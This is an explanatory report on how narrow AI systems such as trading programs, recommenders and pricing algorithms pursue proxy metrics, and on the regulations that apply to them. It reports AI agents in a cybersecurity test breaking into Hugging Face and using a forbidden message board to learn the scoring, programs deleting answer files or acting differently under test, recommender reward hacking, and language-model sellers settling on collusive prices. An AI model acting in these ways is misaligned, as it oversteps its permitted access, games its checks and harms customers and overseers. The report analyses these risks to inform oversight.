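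Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. ESMA recommends that firms consider AI in their annual assessments and be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. The law firm CMS remarks in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently treat AI trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

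The briefing lists retraining a machine learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This especially matters for programs that learn continuously, because they have no obvious point at which to retest. A firm could regularly compare the live program with its last tested version and retest when the two differ too much.

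### Which behaviour the limits would stop

The limits work best against sudden floods of orders. A cap on repeated execution would probably have stopped Knight Capital's runaway orders early on.

Spoofing is harder to stop this way, because each misleading order can have an ordinary size and price. A message limit reduces how often a program can place and cancel orders but doesn't distinguish spoofing from legitimate cancellations. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to monitor their trading automatically for signs of market manipulation. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation applies to orders that give misleading signals, so it depends less on intent than the US ban on spoofing does. It could more easily cover a program like Byrd's, which learned to spoof without being instructed to.

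None of these limits would prevent the restraint that Dou and colleagues found, because their programs traded less than competitive traders would and the rules set no minimum amount of trading. Testing before release might also miss the behaviour, because it depends on other firms' programs. A firm would have to test its program alongside other learning programs, and real rivals might still behave differently.

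The Bank of England has warned about models that learn to profit from market stress, a risk that falls somewhere between these cases. Price limits and a kill function could reduce the damage once a crisis had begun, but neither would identify a program that had helped start the crisis by placing many small, valid orders.

### Changing the market around the programs

An exchange can also change how much the programs gain from an action. In *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated ten dealers that learn how much to charge for trading. Each dealer quotes a price 1 to 7 ticks from the reference price, where a tick is the smallest price step, and customers pay that difference when they trade.

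The exchange can't see how the dealers learn, but it decides which of them receives each customer order. Normally it divides orders equally. In about one in five decisions, it intervenes by announcing, before the dealers quote, that it will send more orders to those with better prices. During an intervention, a dealer that undercuts its nine rivals by three ticks gets roughly half the orders instead of a tenth.

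Dealers may have good reason to charge more when prices are volatile, since their holdings can lose value quickly. The exchange therefore uses recent public price data to aim its interventions at calm periods. Wu and colleagues compared this rule with one that intervened equally strongly but at random times. Dealers trained further under each rule before the comparison, so the results reflect how they adapted. The table shows the average cost to customers in ticks.

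| Period | Interventions aimed at calm periods | Interventions at random times |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6.307 | 6.347 |
| High risk | 6.440 | 6.309 |
| All | 6.351 | 6.342 |

Targeting the rule at calm periods lowered costs in those periods in all 20 separately trained groups of dealers, but by less than 1 percent. Costs rose in risky periods, and customers as a whole paid slightly more. The targeted rule is worthwhile only for an exchange that weights costs in calm periods at least 1.38 times as heavily as costs in risky ones. In four of five other market settings, however, the overall cost fell.

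Costs in calm periods depended much more on the link between a dealer's own quote and its orders than on timing. They rose by 0.224 ticks when the exchange gave each dealer the orders that another dealer's quote had attracted, and by 0.034 ticks when dealers learned of each intervention one step late.

The researchers also briefly forced single dealers to undercut the others. Dealers usually went back to wide quotes within ten decisions, but the undercutting dealer lost no orders afterwards and its rivals didn't measurably cut their prices. The wide quotes therefore don't seem to depend on punishment. A simpler explanation is that dealers have little reason to compete, because in the main version of this market a better price brings no extra orders unless the exchange intervenes. Aiming at calm periods still helped in versions where 5 or 10 percent of orders always followed the better quotes,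 but Wu and colleagues didn't test markets where most orders follow them.

### Recommenders under the Digital Services Act

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for and reduce serious risks from their services, including harm to elections, children and users' physical and mental well-being. Platforms must assess these risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them, and must consider how their recommenders contribute. The Act doesn't set numerical limits on what a recommender may do, but platforms must offer a version of each one that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

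An independent auditor, chosen and paid by the platform, checks compliance every year. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. The audits cover much more than recommenders, including complaint handling and advert archives. For the risk assessment, the auditor examines how the platform identified its risks and whether its response was adequate. A platform can therefore receive a positive opinion even if nobody has tested whether its recommender learned to change its users.

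Recommenders also don't all have to meet a standard measure. Meta's correction of housing adverts had a numerical target, which outsiders could test but which also gave Meta a proxy metric to satisfy. The Digital Services Act gives platforms more freedom to choose measures, whether because they are suitable or because they are convenient.

The European Commission can investigate further than the annual auditors. It can demand explanations of how an algorithm works and fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's recommender, including a planned switch to one based on Grok, X's language model.

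In February, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It cited the highly personalised recommender, endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. Late-night use also rose in the sleep reminder experiment, and a risk assessment based only on the campaign's purpose would have missed the increase.

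Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. This data could include experiments a platform has already run, such as comparisons between recommenders trained on immediate clicks and those trained on later engagement. Researchers aren't entitled to run new experiments on the platform's users.

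## How these risks differ from those of general-purpose systems

Both narrow and general-purpose systems can go wrong because a score stands in for what people want, but a general-purpose system has many more ways to raise its score. A trading program can only place and cancel orders, so an exchange can limit it by capping its orders. Nobody can write such a short list of limits for a general-purpose system, such as a language model agent with a web browser and a command line.

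### Reach beyond the task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of agents took part and that agents had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

A program in the digital evolution experiments did something similar on a small scale when it deleted the files that held the correct answers. It could do this only because the researchers had left the files where it could access them, whereas the OpenAI agents used general skills to enter another organisation's computers. A news feed is also trained to raise a score, but it can only choose posts, so it can't tamper with the servers that count the clicks.

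Restricting a system to a few actions limits the kinds of harm it can do, but not the amount. Knight Capital's obsolete code could only send orders, and it still caused an enormous loss.

### What the system knows

The pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues simulated had only one piece of information about a rival, its last price. A language model's training text covers cartels, price wars and competition law, so the model may not need trial and error to find a strategy.

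A language model's training text can also bring unwanted associations into a recommender. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a language model recommended cheaper restaurants to people whose names were associated with the Black community. A recommender trained only on clicks could learn a similar bias, but its engineers would have the data that caused it.

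Narrow systems can behave differently under test without any concept of a test. Charles Ofria's digital organisms did so because the test's inputs were recognisable and the organisms that reacted to them survived. An auditor can prevent this by replaying inputs from real use. This method is less reliable with a general-purpose agent, which may infer from many small clues that a task is artificial, even if it has never encountered that test.

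### New settings and speed

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained pricing algorithms with new partners, the algorithms' high prices mostly disappeared. A strategy that depends on familiar partners is unlikely to spread from one market to another by itself. A general-purpose model can apply what it has learned to a new market, and thousands of companies may use the same model, so a bad tendency can appear in many places at once. Narrow software carries this risk mainly when many firms buy it from the same supplier, as landlords did with RealPage.

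Narrow systems are usually much faster than general-purpose ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that races between traders on the London Stock Exchange last microseconds and account for a substantial share of trading. High-frequency traders amplified the Flash Crash of May 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices, though they didn't trigger it.

Exchanges can slow such races down. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Another method, the frequent batch auction, treats all orders that arrive within a short interval as simultaneous, so being slightly faster brings no advantage. However, no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, the share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more efficient.

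### How the harm builds up

Narrow systems such as feeds and pricing programs usually do harm through many effects that are each too small to notice, whereas a break-in by a general-purpose system happens at a specific time and has a victim who can report it. If a feed kept each of 400 million users for one extra minute a day, the total would be 6.7 million hours a day, and only a comparison between large groups of users would reveal it. But narrow systems can also fail suddenly, as Knight Capital's losses and the Flash Crash show, and a general-purpose assistant could do the same kind of gradual harm as a feed.

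### Are narrow systems a serious danger?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether narrow systems that don't act as agents could cause the gravest harms. He was responding to another researcher, Paul Christiano, who had described how powerful optimisation for easily measured goals could gradually replace human intentions in steering society.

In one example, a system rewarded for lowering the number of reported crimes could score well by suppressing reports. But surveys would still show how much crime there was, so to keep up the deception the system would have to outmanoeuvre people trying to expose it. Ngo argued that this takes reasoning about as broad as a human's, so the system would no longer be narrow. He also expected governments to act against technology doing obvious damage. He thought addictive feeds could become a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

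Ngo took manipulation more seriously because a system could become very good at it through narrow training alone. Data on how people react is plentiful, persuading one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly.

Christiano replied that the scenario had never depended on whether systems were narrow or agentic. Measurable goals are easier to pursue, so companies and governments that pursue them tend to outcompete those whose goals are hard to measure. Ngo later removed the criticism from one version of the essay, because Christiano had not meant the scenario to be about narrow systems.

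Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about whether Facebook's feed steers society. Ngo thought it does so weakly, towards polarisation. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast only in a trivial sense. He thought a company's experiments comparing versions of a product come much closer to real steering, because running them on more users for longer would push the world towards whatever the company selects for. The simulations by Krueger and colleagues support this view, since selecting between learners revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden.

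Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about measurement. Feedback for training has to be easy to collect, but a company can check a deployed system much more carefully. Ngo argued that a system trained only on the easily collected feedback would have had no practice at fooling the careful checks. Christiano expected developers to train systems to do well on whatever measures they use to judge them. Pinterest has done roughly that by rewarding its system in training for early signs that users will keep coming back. On this point, recommenders seem to be developing as Christiano expected. But the field experiments on feeds have found modest effects, which fits Ngo's view that such systems are not a catastrophic threat on their own.

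### Narrow AI as the safer path

Some researchers want AI development to favour limited systems for safety reasons. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that many specialised AI services could together do what people want from a single general agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not act. It would know a great deal about the world, so its safety would depend on having no goals of its own and few ways to act.

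The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that such limits would not last because companies would turn their tools into agents. He reasoned that an agent that can act is more useful than a tool that waits for a person, and that it can learn faster by choosing which data to collect.

A different objection is that narrowness doesn't correct a bad score. The simulated cars that Pan and colleagues trained could only drive, and they still stopped on the ramp. Narrowness also doesn't prevent harm from several systems interacting, as in the pricing simulations. It is a good defence against a system that reaches beyond its task, but little protection against one that does its task badly. Branwen also seems to have been right about the commercial pressure, judging by recent recommenders.

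### Recommenders that generate their answers

Most feeds score a list of existing posts. A generative recommender instead predicts the code of the item a user will choose next. Each item has a short code, for example three numbers from 0 to 255, which the model produces piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words.

Engineers first train a recommender model to imitate past choices and then improve it with reinforcement learning or related methods. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become standard practice, with systems at the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD, at Pinterest and at the video platform Kuaishou. It is therefore becoming outdated to describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as largely experimental.

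According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), Kuaishou added reinforcement learning because a model that only imitates logs of past recommendations can do little better than the older recommender that made them. The engineers had the model propose 512 videos for each of a small sample of users. A second model scored each video by combining predictions of viewing, likes, comments and other reactions.

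Most possible codes don't belong to any video, and the training had the unwanted effect of making the model produce many more of these invalid codes. According to the report, penalising a poor video moves probability to the code that is already most likely and away from nearly everything else. Other valid codes can then become as unlikely as invalid ones. The engineers added a separate reward for valid codes.

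Chen and colleagues found a less visible problem. In their experiments, the model proposed 16 items and was rewarded if one matched the item the user chose. When one did, training penalised the other 15, although the user might have liked some of them and similar users may have chosen them.

On a dataset of office products, this raised a standard ranking score for the top ten results from 11.6 to 12.6 percent. But the share of users whose next choice appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.8 to 47.7 percent. This loss matters because many companies pass hundreds of candidates to another ranking system, and a team that checks only the top ten would miss it. Adding a training term that preserves the original order of items outside the 16 proposals recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost.

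The model in these experiments began as Qwen2.5, a general-purpose language model, but after training, it could still only recommend items. The flaw in the metric is the same kind found in much simpler systems.

### Rewarding real viewing time

Kuaishou's engineers worried that their recommender would learn to exploit errors in the model that scored it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that learns from users' behaviour instead of that model's scores. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, those with an explicit "dislike" count as failures, and the training ignores the rest.

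The report says that this can avoid reward hacking. It does remove one source of error, but viewing time is still a proxy metric.

When the new version learned only from videos that the older system had recommended, people spent 0.17 percent more time in the main app but watched 0.9 percent fewer videos and wrote 5 percent fewer comments. When it also learned from its own recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.23 percent, video views by 0.7 percent and comments by 6.4 percent. Learning from its own recommendations improved nearly every measure, but it also creates the feedback loop that makes auto-induced distributional shift possible.

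In another test, the new model handled every request for 1 percent of users. Likes, follows, comments and shares rose by 9.6 to 29.2 percent, but views of videos too new to have much data fell by 44.7 percent in the main app and 36.7 percent in a lighter version of it. The reward had no term for new videos, so training did nothing to protect them. The drop looks more like a side effect than a strategy, but it could hurt people who are just starting to post.

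### Changing the objective without retraining

A generative recommender's objective can also change while it is running. In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another Kuaishou team adjusts each choice by its predicted business value:

New weight = original probability × e^(value ÷ β)

Here β controls how closely the system keeps to its original behaviour. Suppose video A has a probability of 0.6 and a value of 0.2, while video B has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0.8 (all invented). The real system applies the formula to each part of an item's code, but treating each video as a single choice gives:

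β = 1: A gets 0.73 and B gets 0.22

β = 0.2: A gets 1.63 and B gets 5.46

Lowering β makes the recommender favour B without any retraining. The company can also change what counts as value, for example from clicks to virtual gifts. A rule that requires new tests only after retraining would miss both changes.

Kuaishou also uses a generative model to suggest searches below its videos. In *OneBar*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that clicks sometimes favour sensational or inappropriate searches, so they trained the model to suggest nothing when a video looks unsafe. The system increased clicks on suggestions by 18.7 percent, mostly because it showed more of them, and the share of poor suggestions fell by 9 percentage points. It only suggests searches, but it writes them itself, so nobody can review every possible suggestion in advance.

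### Notifications that schedule themselves

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, uses a learning system to decide when to send people notifications. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the system agentic because it also decides when it will next run. It has three components, none of which is a language model. One chooses how long to wait, another decides whether to send anything, and the third blocks requests that seem unlikely to be worthwhile.

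The system aims for a high value of:

Future visits − λ × future cases of people switching notifications off

The company can change λ, the weight on annoyance, without retraining the system. In a 14-day experiment, the system raised the number of days people used the app by 0.28 percent, and 1.9 percent fewer people switched notifications off. The system also cut computing costs by 79 percent. These results show why companies may want systems that choose when to act.

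Zhang and colleagues recognised that the system might schedule itself far too often, so they added fixed rules that block it for some minutes after it sends a notification and after a person uses the app. They also kept the scheduling component simple, because a more powerful design could easily exploit errors in its reward when the data were noisy.

This system is an agent because it plans ahead and chooses when to act, but it is still narrow because it can only wait or send a notification. In the researchers' example, it plans over a single day, so it has little direct incentive to build habits whose benefits would come months later.

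### Language models that set prices

A general-purpose language model can do a narrow job. In October 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects* reported an experiment in which four sellers used language models to set prices. The market followed the same demand formula as the Q-learning experiments, but with four sellers the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

The models were each provider's cheapest version of Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, with reasoning off or set to a minimum. Each model's instructions were to maximise its long-run profit, and didn't mention competitors' strategies. In each of 200 rounds, each model received prices from the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. The models couldn't communicate. The study ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each. The table shows results from the last 50 rounds for eight of these combinations, with a collusion index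 based on profits.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
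| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT sellers have a negative index because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, not because they competed. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the overpricing.

Claude sellers settled on high prices within 10 to 15 rounds, while the Q-learning programs needed an average of 850,000. The language models did no training during the game, so their behaviour came from their earlier training and the recent prices they were given. They therefore didn't need the long learning time that makes collusion between Q-learning programs seem impractical.

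### Who raised prices, and who profited

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before these models largely stopped changing them. A market with a high starting price therefore tended to settle at a high price. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were newly undercut by a rival cut their own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that sellers punished undercutting, so the high prices may not meet the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion.

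Gemini raised prices, but the models paired with it gained more. In markets shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the lower price brought DeepSeek higher profits. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When all four competed, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. A court that looked for the seller with the highest profits could therefore pick one that had only followed another seller's price increases.

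The models' notes were a poor predictor of their prices. Words such as "collude" appeared in 34 percent of DeepSeek's notes, compared with 21 percent of Claude's, although DeepSeek's own markets were much more competitive.

Mixing models made no significant difference on average. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the average single-model market, but the evidence for the other mixtures is weak given the number of comparisons. The study used one set of instructions, and Fish and colleagues had earlier found that small changes in wording can affect prices. Larger models might also behave differently.

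*Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language models chose how much to sell. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. So the rules a seller writes into a model's instructions probably can't replace checking its prices.

### Language models that trade

Less is known about language models as traders. Aldridge describes agents that already search for, negotiate over and pay for goods with little or no human involvement. Researchers have also studied collusion in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices, as on a stock exchange.

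In classic experiments, traders that bid at random but could not trade at a loss achieved nearly as much of the possible gain from trade as people did. Aldridge concludes that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its rules. But in the pricing game, where all the sellers faced the same rules, average prices ranged from near the competitive level to well above the monopoly level, depending on the model. Good rules may be enough to make a market efficient when traders bid at random, but not when they hold back from competing.

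### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider must document the model and, if it poses a systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

For other systems, the Act's duties depend mainly on what people use them for. The high-risk list includes placing targeted job adverts and pricing life and health insurance, but not ordinary price-setting, trading or news feeds. A recommender that can only produce video codes would probably not count as a general-purpose model, however large. The Digital Services Act covers feeds on the largest platforms, and trading programs have their own rules. A shop's pricing program falls mainly under competition law, which focuses on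 agreements between firms.

The *International AI Safety Report* focuses on general-purpose AI, so most systems that learn to set prices or rank posts fall outside its scope. A language model that sets prices falls within its scope, and the AI Act's duties apply to the model's provider. But testing each model separately would not have predicted the results of the pricing game. With the same instructions and costs, two DeepSeek sellers charged an average of 1.79 alongside Gemini and 1.53 alongside Claude.
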